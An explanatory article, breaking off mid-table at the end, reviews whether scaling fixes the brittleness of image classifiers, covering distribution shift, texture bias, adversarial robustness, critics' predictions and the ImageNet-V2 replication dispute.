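# Predictions that scaling would not fix the brittleness of vision models

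## Image classifiers, robustness and scale

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. Since 2012 the best classifiers have been neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions of numbers called parameters. By 2015 such networks made fewer mistakes than a trained person on the field's standard test. Over the same years, researchers found that changes to an image that hardly trouble a person could make these networks much less accurate. This weakness is usually called brittleness, and its absence robustness. Many researchers concluded that scaling, meaning larger models, more training data and more computation, would not remove it. Their prediction covers several faults and several kinds of scaling, and whether it is right can depend on the combination.

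### What a classifier does, and how ImageNet tests it

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the list has 150,528 entries. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Programmers usually rescale the scores so that they add up to 100%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015. For a photograph of a cat, the scores were 71.1% for "tabby cat", 17.3% for "grey fox" and 3.3% for "Siamese cat". The classifier can only choose from a fixed list of classes, so it assigns one even to an object that belongs to none of them.

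ImageNet supplied most of the examples. It is a collection of photographs sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a dictionary of English arranged by meaning. In August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). In work on robustness, "ImageNet" nearly always means the smaller set used in a yearly competition that began in 2010. From 2012 on, that set had 1,000 classes (120 of them dog breeds), 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers searched for images online using the class names and their synonyms, in English and in translation, then paid crowd workers to vote on whether each result showed the named object. They checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

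The validation and test photographs came from the same collection procedure as the training photographs. A high score therefore means that a model does well on new pictures of the kind it trained on, but doesn't show how it would do on other kinds.

Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A classifier cannot determine which fruit the label refers to, so the competition allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose label is among the five highest-scoring classes, and top-1 accuracy is the share whose label is the highest-scoring class. Geirhos and colleagues report a top-5 accuracy of 92.86% and a top-1 accuracy of 76.13% for ResNet-50. Error is 100% minus accuracy.

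*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, lists the winning top-5 error rates in an image classification contest: 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 (by a network called AlexNet), 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. A trained person's error rate was roughly 5%. The organisers retired the contest after 2017. The failures described next were surprising because of these results.

### A kettle, a cat and a doctored photograph

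Distribution shift occurs when test images differ systematically from the training images. For example, a classifier trained almost entirely on catalogue-style photographs of kettles, upright and seen from the side, may fail to recognise a kettle lying on a kitchen floor and photographed from directly above, although a person would recognise it. Researchers call the shift natural when the new images are unmodified, such as other photographs, drawings or views from odd angles. This distinguishes it from shifts caused by blur, noise and other distortions that a program adds.

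ImageNet leans towards the catalogue view because people photograph things from the front. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a library of 3D object models, tried to test how this affects recognition. It rendered each object from 12 random orientations and compared how often a vision model named the object correctly from a random angle with how often it did so from at least one of the twelve. The gap was large, but some of it arises because twelve tries beat one even where the angle makes no difference. The result therefore suggests that viewpoint matters but doesn't cleanly measure how much.

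Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to fill the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50's top three labels were "Indian elephant" (63.9%), "indri", a lemur (26.4%), and "black swan" (9.6%). People mostly go by the outline and answer "cat". In an ordinary photograph, outline and surface agree, so a network can do well on ImageNet while relying mainly on texture, without this showing in its score. Researchers call a model's tendency to use shape rather than texture its shape bias. A model could come to rely more on shape and still do badly at recognizing a kettle on a floor.

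The third fault appears when someone deliberately alters an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets right. Using the model's parameters, they work out whether to nudge each of the 150,528 brightness values up or down, by at most 8 steps on the scale of 255. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier now gives a wrong answer, often with a high score. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the search procedure that finds it is called an attack.

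### Average case and worst case

Tests with odd viewpoints, conflicting textures, blur or noise measure a model's average-case error, which is the share of a fixed set of images that it gets wrong. In an adversarial attack, an opponent studies the particular model and chooses the most damaging change the rules allow for each photograph. The worst-case error is the share of photographs for which at least one permitted change leads to a wrong answer.

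Average error and worst-case error can differ greatly. If each brightness value in a photograph may change by up to 8 whole steps in either direction, it has 17 possible settings, and the number of permitted versions of the photograph has about 185,000 digits. If a classifier gets one in a billion of those versions wrong, random noise of that strength will almost never fool it, but the photograph still counts as a failure when measuring worst-case error. A model can therefore improve a great deal on new photographs while attacks still fool it almost every time, so evidence that scaling helps with one problem does not show that it helps with the other.

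The rules of the attack need a precise form. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to the brightness values and $\varepsilon$ for the limit, both as fractions of the full range. The perturbation budget in the so-called L-infinity norm is then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

An attacker may change every value in the picture, but none by more than the budget $\varepsilon$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of models by their resistance to attack, uses $\varepsilon = 8/255$ (about 3% of the range) for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in ten classes, and $4/255$ for ImageNet. Results at different budgets are not comparable, which is easy to forget when one paper quotes a percentage from another.

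Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. For $N$ test images $x_n$ with labels $y_n$, where $f(x)_c$ is the score of class $c$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_c f(x_n+\delta)_c = y_n\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the minimum selects the worst permitted change. Nobody can compute that minimum exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of images still classified correctly. This share is an upper bound, because a better attack can lower it but never raise it. On the RobustBench ranking of 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 model classified 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and 66.58% under the standard set of attacks,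 and a further attack lowered the second figure only to 66.56%. But Croce and colleagues warn that in other cases, badly chosen attacks have made models look much more robust than they were.

They also concede that resistance to small changes in brightness values is a narrow notion of robustness, which they consider necessary but not sufficient. Rotating a kettle, for example, changes those values by far more than this notion covers.

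### What can be scaled

Scaling a vision model can mean increasing the number of parameters, the number of distinct images in the training set (data), or the total arithmetic of training (computation). Computation rises with the size of the model and with the number of images it processes, counting repeats. In papers that report "more scale", all three have often increased together.

Most of the pessimism came from classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. These typically had tens of millions of parameters, and AlexNet had 60 million. The most important comparison is with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images from the web and their accompanying text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*).

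CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training uses batches of 32,768 pictures with their texts, and adjusts both networks so that the two lists are similar for true pairs and different for mismatched ones. The trained model can then sort pictures into classes it was not trained on. To classify a picture, one encodes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a kettle", and chooses the class whose encoded phrase is closest to the encoded picture. With this method, called zero-shot classification, CLIP reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, about the level of ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images.

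Meta released two large image encoders in 2025. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) kept CLIP's method of matching images and text, while *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) was trained on images alone.

| Model | Parameters (image side) | Training images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ImageNet classifier, 2015–2019 | tens of millions | 1.28 million, in 1,000 classes | Russakovsky and colleagues (images) |
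| CLIP, largest transformer version, 2021 | about 300 million | 400 million, with text | Radford and colleagues; Siméoni and colleagues (parameters) |
| Perception Encoder, largest version, 2025 | 1.88 billion | 5.4 billion, with text | Bolya and colleagues |
| DINOv3, 2025 | 6.7 billion | about 1.7 billion, without text | Siméoni and colleagues |

CLIP was trained on roughly 300 times as many images as ImageNet contains, and Perception Encoder on more than 4,000 times as many. Counting repeats, CLIP processed 12.8 billion images in 32 passes through its data, and Perception Encoder processed 86 billion.

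Progress since 2021 has not always come with both larger image encoders and more training data, though. The encoders inside current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are often no larger than CLIP's. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports that the encoders in the Qwen3-VL family have 0.3 to 0.4 billion parameters, even when the whole model has 235 billion, and that those in InternVL3.5 have either 0.3 or 5.5 billion. For SigLIP 2, whose encoder Qwen3-VL uses, the growth was in training instead. Its version with 400 million parameters trained on 40 billion image-text examples, counting repeats, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026). But the encoder in *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a model with about a trillion parameters, trained on about 300 million image-text pairs, fewer than CLIP did.

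The training recipe also changes, and its effect is easy to mistake for that of scale. Bolya and colleagues held the data and computation fixed and changed only details of the training procedure. For example, showing the model sharper images in a final stage of training raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and average accuracy on six test sets, most of which had some distribution shift, by 1.4 points.

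### More images, or more kinds of image

Doubling ImageNet by repeating the same searches would add a million photographs much like the first million, with the same 1,000 classes and with objects such as kettles still mostly upright. Radford and colleagues instead searched the web for images whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, drawn largely from the vocabulary of English Wikipedia. They kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs per query so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones.

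Vision models had been trained at very large scale before CLIP. Radford and colleagues mention a 2018 system that trained on up to 3.5 billion Instagram photographs and took 19 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year, or the equivalent). The main training run of their best CLIP model took 12 days on 256 processors, or a little over 8 GPU-years. Processors differ, so the comparison is rough, but scale alone plainly did not set CLIP apart. The earlier system learned to predict hashtags tied to ImageNet's classes, whereas CLIP learned from free text about almost anything.

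An experiment by Siméoni and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the mix of images. They trained one model on a raw pool of about 17 billion Instagram images and another on a much smaller subset, which an algorithm chose by grouping the images by appearance and sampling evenly across the groups. With a simple classifier fitted on top of each model, ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same, at 84.8% for the raw pool and 85.4% for the balanced subset. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 72.3% on ObjectNet, a test set of household objects in unusual positions, and from 70.1% to 81.3% on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. Both models trained for 200,000 steps, which at the batch size of the main run is about 0.8 billion images. Both collections contained more than that, so neither model ran out of images, and the gains came from which images were used.

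## What critics and optimists predicted

Most of the pessimistic predictions date from 2017 to 2019, before CLIP, and they contain at least three different claims. The weakest is that more data of the same kind, such as another million catalogue-style photographs, will not help. A stronger claim is that no feasible amount of data, model size or computation will help unless the methods change too. The strongest is that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples, cannot produce robust vision at all. These claims are easy to confuse in hindsight, and the best-known critics claimed much less than the strongest one.

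### "Diminishing returns"

Boris Katz, a research scientist at MIT, and his colleagues built ObjectNet, a test set on which leading models did far worse than on ImageNet. "People feed these detectors huge amounts of data, but there are diminishing returns," he said in MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world’s best computer vision models*, because "you can't view an object from every angle and in every context". He called for "better, smarter algorithms". VentureBeat's *MIT and IBM’s ObjectNet shows that AI struggles at object detection* (2019) carried the same remarks that December.

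The ObjectNet team also warned that bigger versions of their dataset, which shows objects from odd angles, "won't necessarily" lead to better results. When they trained models on half of ObjectNet, accuracy on the other half rose only slightly. Dan Gutfreund of IBM, a co-author, blamed the design of the models, since nothing in their architecture represents the fact that objects are three-dimensional and can turn. But half of ObjectNet is about 25,000 photographs, roughly 2% of the number in ImageNet's training set. The experiment shows that training on a small number of photographs from odd angles doesn't solve the problem, but it provides little evidence about the effect of training on hundreds of millions of varied images.

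"Diminishing returns" is also compatible with scaling that works. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained on 1 million images gets half of a difficult test wrong, and that every tenfold increase in data removes a fifth of the remaining errors. The error rate falls to 40% at 10 million images, 32% at 100 million and 25.6% at a billion. Each extra image in the last step reduces the error rate over 150 times less than in the first, so Katz would be right about the returns, even though the error rate has almost halved. Without a threshold, or a statement of how fast the returns shrink, we can't tell what result would have proved him wrong.

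François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote the Keras software library, had used the same phrase two years earlier. In *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus quotes him as writing on 18 December 2017 that in vision and speech "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". This was a fair description of the ImageNet contest, where the winning error rate fell far less after 2015 than in the early years. But the remark is about recent progress, not about unusual photographs or attacks.

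Dileep George, cofounder of the AI company Vicarious, gave a different explanation in Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better*. He took the ObjectNet results to mean that "we have spent tons of our resources overfitting on ImageNet", meaning that researchers had tuned their models too closely to that benchmark. His comment could support optimism about scaling as much as the pessimism people often read into it. If the trouble lies in ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of images might remove it without any new kind of algorithm.

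### Marcus and the wall

Marcus, then at New York University, wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten concerns. Nine of the headings contain "thus far", and the tenth contains "may be problematic". MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) soon dropped these hedges, calling the list "10 major hurdles" under the label "Deep learning's limits".

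Marcus's central argument rests on an experiment from 1997. He trained small neural networks to output whatever binary number he put in, using only even numbers for training. The networks then handled some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111 in binary), for example, a network would answer 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output never had to switch on during training, and the networks kept leaving it off. Adding more units or layers did not help.

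This is a clear example of scaling that fails. The larger networks still failed, and adding more even numbers would only have supplied more of the same data. But by Marcus's own account, the networks could learn their training examples and interpolate between them. They could not extrapolate beyond the region the examples covered, so including odd numbers in the training should have removed the failure. His argument therefore supports the claim that more of the same data would not help, but leaves open how much a wider collection would.

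He partly concedes this for images. He says that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures, widens the range of examples a network has seen, and that it works better for flat images than for language. With infinite data and computing power, he writes, "there might be little need for any other technique". He also calls deep learning "a valuable tool" for perceptual classification, where data are plentiful. The wall he had in mind was mostly an obstacle to artificial general intelligence, which would need reasoning, language and common sense. Even there he advised combining deep learning with other tools, and wrote, "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning."

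Marcus observed that, as of 2018, researchers had found "no robust solution" to adversarial examples in the four years since they first described the problem. He treated the weakness as another case of models failing outside the training region. That explanation fits a kettle seen from above, which is far from the training photographs, but it is less convincing for adversarial images, which differ so little from ordinary photographs that they aren't obviously outside that region.

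### The combinatorial explosion

Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, gave the most developed argument that data can never be enough. Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu, vision researchers at Johns Hopkins University, imagined a graphics program that draws a single object. It has 13 settings, for the camera position, the lighting, the texture and so on. If each setting can take 1,000 values, the number of possible pictures is

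$$1000^{13} = 10^{39}.$$

That is about $10^{30}$ times the size of any dataset they knew of. At 30 images a second, a person sees roughly $10^{9}$ a year. Adding a second object, an obstruction or a new background multiplies the count again. Yuille and Liu therefore concluded that, for complex tasks in unrestricted settings, a training set would have to grow exponentially with the number of things that can vary.

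Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, had come to a similar opinion about changes in viewpoint. Marcus quotes a 2017 paper by Hinton and two colleagues about convolutional networks, the standard vision models at the time. These networks apply the same pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, so they still recognise an object that has moved sideways. To handle other changes in viewpoint, the three researchers wrote, the networks would need either exponentially more detectors or exponentially more labelled training images. They warned of "exponential inefficiencies" in the networks "that may lead to their demise".

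The strength of the argument from $10^{39}$ pictures depends heavily on how finely one divides each setting. With 3 values per setting instead of 1,000, the 13 settings give about 1.6 million pictures, close to the size of ImageNet. With 5 values they give 1.2 billion, fewer than Perception Encoder trained on. These counts are for one object, and a thousand classes would need a thousand times as many. Two objects with 13 settings each give 2.5 trillion combinations at 3 values per setting, so the argument is stronger for crowded scenes, which Yuille and Liu aimed it at, than for naming the main object in a photograph.

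No learner succeeds by covering all the combinations. Yuille and Liu's own figures show that people do not, and classifiers correctly label ImageNet test photographs they have never seen. Because there are so many combinations, a vision system must generalise from a tiny sample. The conclusion that deep networks will fail also requires the premise that they generalise badly. Yuille and Liu supply that premise by comparing a network to a dictionary of image templates. They write that such networks can blend the patterns they know but "cannot extrapolate much beyond the patterns they have seen".

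The argument depends on whether a network can learn to treat the settings separately, which Yuille and Liu call factorizing. A network that learned how lighting changes the look of mugs, and could apply this to kettles, would not need to see every kettle under every light. If all 13 settings were fully separable, 13,000 pictures would be enough to show every value of each one, but if every setting interacted with every other, a network might need close to the full $10^{39}$. Yuille and Liu describe it as "an open issue" whether deep networks can learn such features, which is a question for experiments.

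Yuille and Liu had some evidence that networks of the time were sensitive to viewpoint and context. In tests with computer-drawn rooms, one widely used detector scored 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1 at finding a sofa from one direction with the camera raised 30 degrees, but only 0.1 from the same direction with the camera at 60 degrees. After someone pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle, a network labelled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird. Yuille and Liu thought this dependence on context was a more serious problem than adversarial examples, and pointed out that most other vision algorithms would be much easier to attack than deep networks.

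Yuille and Liu's wording grew stronger over time. Their May 2018 abstract said that methods like deep networks "may run into fundamental difficulties". The January 2019 revision said it "seems highly unlikely" that such methods "in their current forms" can deal with the combinatorial explosion. A shorter version published that year in The Gradient, *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, calls for "complementary approaches" that build scenes from parts and model how the three-dimensional world produces an image. But they also wrote that none of the problems were "necessarily deal-breakers" and that deep networks would surely be part of the solution. They expected great success in medical imaging, where the surroundings vary little (the pancreas is always next to the duodenum).

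Yuille and Liu limit their claim to current methods and expressly set aside the strongest claim. A high score on a fixed test set would be only partial evidence against them, because they apply the same reasoning to testing. If there are too many possible scenes to train on, there are also too many to test on, and a high average score on 50,000 photographs could hide failures in rare and dangerous cases, such as a baby sitting in the road. They wanted researchers to search for a model's worst cases, for example by varying obstructions and materials in ways that would not confuse a person.

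### Whether accuracy costs robustness

The predictions so far concern limits to improvement, but *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) raised the possibility that progress on ordinary photographs makes models more vulnerable to attack. The researchers took 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, from AlexNet to NASNet, and attacked each with the same 1,000 photographs, leaving out those it already got wrong. For every photograph, they searched for the smallest change that would make the model give a randomly chosen wrong answer. Nearly all the attacks worked, so they compared the models by how large the change had to be.

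For six of the models they fitted a line,

$$d = 0.029\,\ln(1-a) + 0.062,$$

where $a$ is top-1 accuracy as a fraction and $d$ is the size of the change, measured as the largest shift in any brightness value. On this line, AlexNet, with 56.9% accuracy, falls to changes of about 3.8% of the brightness range, and NASNet, with 82.7%, to changes of about 1.1%. Halving the error rate costs 0.02 in $d$. Su and colleagues conjectured that "naively pursuing high-accuracy models may come with the great risks of lacking robustness".

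The evidence for a trade-off is weaker than the formula suggests, because the six models were chosen from the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model in the study was both more accurate and harder to fool. Along any such frontier, one quantity must fall as the other rises, whatever the underlying relation between them. It is more informative that none of the 18 models combined high accuracy with AlexNet's resistance. Low accuracy did not guarantee resistance, since one of the MobileNets, a family of small networks for phones, had 59.1% accuracy and was among the easiest to fool.

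The line must bend somewhere. It reaches zero at about 88% accuracy, where a model would misread even unaltered images, but the best ImageNet accuracy had reached 91.0% by 2023, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. This does not refute the broader conjecture.

Su and colleagues found that a network's design affected its robustness more than its size did. Within three families of similar design, the deeper networks were slightly harder to fool, which is closer to the opposite of what people take from the paper's title. All 18 models were ImageNet classifiers, so the comparison provides no evidence about the effect of more data.

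### What optimists expected

Optimistic predictions about robustness are less specific. Yuille and Liu recall a workshop at MIT in August 2011 where participants disagreed enormously about deep networks, and where Yann LeCun, another of the field's founders, predicted that everyone would soon use them. He was right, but his prediction was about adoption. Marcus quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any "mental task with less than one second of thought". That would include recognising an upside-down chair, which takes a person well under a second. Ng gave no date, and did not specify whether larger models or better ones would make this automation possible.

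The main statement of the optimistic view about adversarial attacks comes from people who rejected it. The FAR.AI essay reports that AI safety researchers had often assumed adversarial robustness to be "a problem that will be solved naturally" as systems became more capable and general. It names nobody who held this view, so it is hard to know how confidently anyone held it. The view is reasonable enough, since adversarial examples may exist only because the networks have learned poor representations. If so, a network that saw as well as a person would be no easier to fool than a person.

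The essay counters this with an experiment on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo itself, and the opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Superhuman skill in one domain therefore did not make KataGo robust. The essay acknowledges that more capable systems are often more robust, and that training image classifiers on other data first makes them somewhat harder to attack. It also leaves open the possibility that systems which are both general and at human level will be naturally robust, which KataGo's defeat cannot rule out because KataGo is not general.

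### How to score the claims

Testing these predictions requires a definition of "fixed". Brittleness on unusual photographs is fixed if a model loses about as much accuracy as people do on the same images, and reliance on texture is fixed if the model's shape bias is about the same as people's on the same images. Adversarial attacks need a different standard, because nobody can compute which change to an image would most mislead a human brain. That weakness is fixed if a model keeps nearly all its accuracy under the strongest known attacks, when they are limited to changes people hardly notice.

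| Fault | More of the same data will not help | No feasible scaling of current methods will help | Deep learning cannot get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual photographs | Holds if the gap between ordinary and unusual photographs stays as ImageNet-like images are added; fails if it closes | Holds if a large gap survives in models trained on billions of varied images; fails if these models lose no more accuracy than people | Fails if any deep network, whatever its design or training, loses no more than people |
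| Texture over shape | Holds if shape bias stays flat as such images are added; fails if it climbs towards the human level | Holds if the largest models trained on varied data still go mainly by texture; fails if they reach the human level | Fails if any deep network reaches the human level |
| Small, chosen changes | Holds if robust accuracy at a fixed budget stays near zero as such images are added; fails if it climbs steadily | Holds if robust accuracy levels off far below ordinary accuracy, or if closing the gap would take unaffordable computation; fails if the two meet | Fails if any deep network keeps its accuracy under attack |

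The last column has no condition under which the claim holds, because no number of failed networks proves that every future one will fail. Neither Marcus nor Yuille and Liu made that claim, so the missing condition matters less. Many results will fall between the conditions in the middle column. If larger models halve a fault and then stop improving, scaling has helped but not fixed it, and a fair verdict has to include both.

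"Current methods" also needs a definition. CLIP learned from captions, whereas the classifiers of 2018 learned from labels, and a determined critic could call that a new method. A workable rule is to count any network trained from examples with no built-in model of objects, parts or three-dimensional space, because Yuille and Liu thought those ingredients were missing. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images designed to fool it, counts as current because it was already in use by 2018. But it is different from simply enlarging a model, so predictions about adversarial attacks need separate verdicts for scaling with and without it.

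Several of the statements are too vague to score even under these rules. Katz and Chollet don't say how fast returns diminish. The ObjectNet team's "won't necessarily" and Su and colleagues' "may come with" are compatible with any outcome. Marcus gives no place or date for his wall, and the natural-robustness assumption has no stated threshold for how capable a system must be before it applies. Hinton's warning is easier to score because it implies that a convolutional network's errors on unfamiliar viewpoints will hardly fall unless the labelled data grow exponentially. Yuille and Liu's judgement about methods in their current forms is also easier to score, provided the tests include a deliberate search for failures as well as an average over photographs.

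## New test sets: ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet

Running a classifier on new photographs is a direct way to test how well its ImageNet score predicts its accuracy elsewhere. Two groups did this in 2019. Researchers at Berkeley replicated ImageNet as closely as they could, so scores should have stayed the same. Researchers at MIT and IBM deliberately varied things that web photographs tend to keep constant, such as object pose and camera angle. Accuracy fell in both cases, and the causes are still partly in dispute.

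### Repeating ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues at Berkeley tested whether researchers had tuned their models too closely to ImageNet, as Dileep George suspected. Researchers had compared models on the same validation photographs for years, so some of the changes that raised the score may have helped only on those photographs. This is known as adaptive overfitting.

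The group searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, for photographs uploaded in about the same years as ImageNet's. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the photographs. Each worker saw a grid of 48 photographs with the definition of one class, and clicked on every photograph that showed an object of that class, regardless of clutter or other objects. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and its selection frequency is the share of them who clicked on it.

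ImageNet's makers had kept only photographs that a clear majority of workers accepted, so copying the dataset faithfully required an equally strict standard. To measure that standard, Recht and colleagues mixed original validation photographs into the grids. On average, 71% of workers selected each original photograph. The group then built three test sets from the same pool, each with ten photographs per class for 1,000 classes, and removed wrong labels by hand.

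| Version | Photographs chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy | Average change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as the original, class by class | 73% | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

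"ImageNet-V2" usually means the matched version, on which models lost about 11 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy. PNASNet, the best model on the old photographs, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. These drops are too large to be sampling error, which is about one point with 10,000 photographs. But accuracy also depends heavily on a detail of the selection procedure. Average accuracy differs by 14 points between the three versions in the table, even though all three contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs that most workers accepted.

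The models kept almost the same order. Among more than 60 of them, AlexNet came 64th on both sets and ResNet-152 came 21st on both. This is hard to square with adaptive overfitting. The newest models came out of the longest period of tuning, so they should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than average. With accuracies in per cent, the line through all the models is

$$a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2 ,$$

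so each point gained on the old photographs went with 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have cost every model about the same amount, which would leave the order and the slope intact.

They did the same for CIFAR-10, where accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points and the ranking of the models again hardly changed. One of the CIFAR-10 models had adversarial training, which made it resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. It fell almost exactly on the line the other models formed, so this resistance gave it no visible advantage on new photographs.

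### Did better models become more robust?

A slope above 1 suggests that they did, and Recht and colleagues describe it that way. However, the same pattern appears if the new photographs are simply harder by a fixed amount for every model. Their paper contains a small mathematical model that makes this easy to check. Each photograph has a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy on that set is

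$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

If the mean difficulty rises and the spread stays the same, $\Phi^{-1}(a)$ falls by the same amount for every classifier, regardless of its skill.

The published accuracies come close to this. AlexNet's drop from 56.5% to 44.0% is a fall of 0.31 on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, compared with 0.34 for ResNet-152, 0.36 for PNASNet, and 0.32 for Fisher vectors, a method that predates deep networks and scored only 35.1% on the old photographs. The best models lose fewer percentage points because they had a wider margin on most photographs, but on this scale none of them was less affected by the added difficulty. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration rather than the true explanation, but it still makes a slope of 1.11 weak evidence of growing robustness.

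### Noise in the votes

The matched version was supposed to be no harder than the original, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that measurement noise made it harder. Ten votes give only a rough measurement of a photograph's selection frequency, and matching on that measurement introduces a predictable bias.

In an example with invented numbers, every photograph is either clear or unclear, and ten workers vote on each one. Each worker has a 90% chance of selecting a clear photograph and a 60% chance of selecting an unclear one. Of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 800 are clear, because ImageNet's makers filtered them. Of 1,000 unfiltered Flickr photographs, only 300 are clear. A clear photograph gets exactly eight votes 19.4% of the time, and an unclear one does 12.1% of the time.

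| Photographs with exactly eight votes | Clear | Unclear | Share that are clear | True selection frequency, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 155 | 24 | 87% | 86% |
| Flickr | 58 | 85 | 41% | 72% |

If we replace eight-vote ImageNet photographs with eight-vote Flickr photographs, most of the replacements will be unclear photographs that happened to get eight votes from their ten workers. A model that correctly names 80% of clear photographs and 50% of unclear ones would score 76% on the ImageNet group and 62% on the Flickr group, losing 14 points without being any worse at either kind of photograph. A new round of voting would show that the Flickr group is less clear, but the original votes can't, because every photograph in both groups got eight.

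More votes weaken the effect without removing it. Engstrom and colleagues work out a smoother case, in which selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the Flickr frequencies follow $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ and ImageNet's follow $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$, then matching with $n$ votes per photograph produces the mixture

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}} .$$

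With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten votes, 29% of the "matched" set is in effect unfiltered Flickr.

To test this on the real photographs, the team collected 40 new votes on each, in grids that mixed both sets. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both figures rose, probably because the team screened its workers more strictly, but ImageNet-V2's was now clearly lower than ImageNet's instead of slightly higher. The old votes also showed signs of the same bias. When the team repeated the original matching with five votes per photograph instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

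Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would score if ImageNet-V2 had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet. Reweighting the photographs by the new votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Estimates from forty votes are still noisy, so they tried two further corrections. The jackknife, a standard method for reducing small-sample bias, reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a full statistical model of the voting reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The last figure depends on the curves they chose to fit. The 5.7-point estimate requires fewer assumptions, and even by that estimate, the matching accounts for about half of the drop.

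The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting. The slope of the line falls to 1.01 ± 0.09, so there is no longer good evidence that later models gained more on the new photographs than on the old. The stable ranking still counts against severe overfitting, but the remaining 3.6-point drop could include a penalty from overfitting that is the same for every model.

### People on the same photographs

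Engstrom and colleagues explain how harder photographs got into ImageNet-V2. Whether the drop in accuracy counts as brittleness depends on whether people also find those photographs harder.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested themselves on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Five of the researchers studied the 1,000 classes for about two months and wrote a 400-page guide to telling them apart. They then labelled 1,000 photographs from each set, shuffled together, taking a median of 26 seconds per photograph. The group counted an answer as right if it matched any valid label, because 18.2% of the ImageNet photographs they had reviewed had more than one.

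| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
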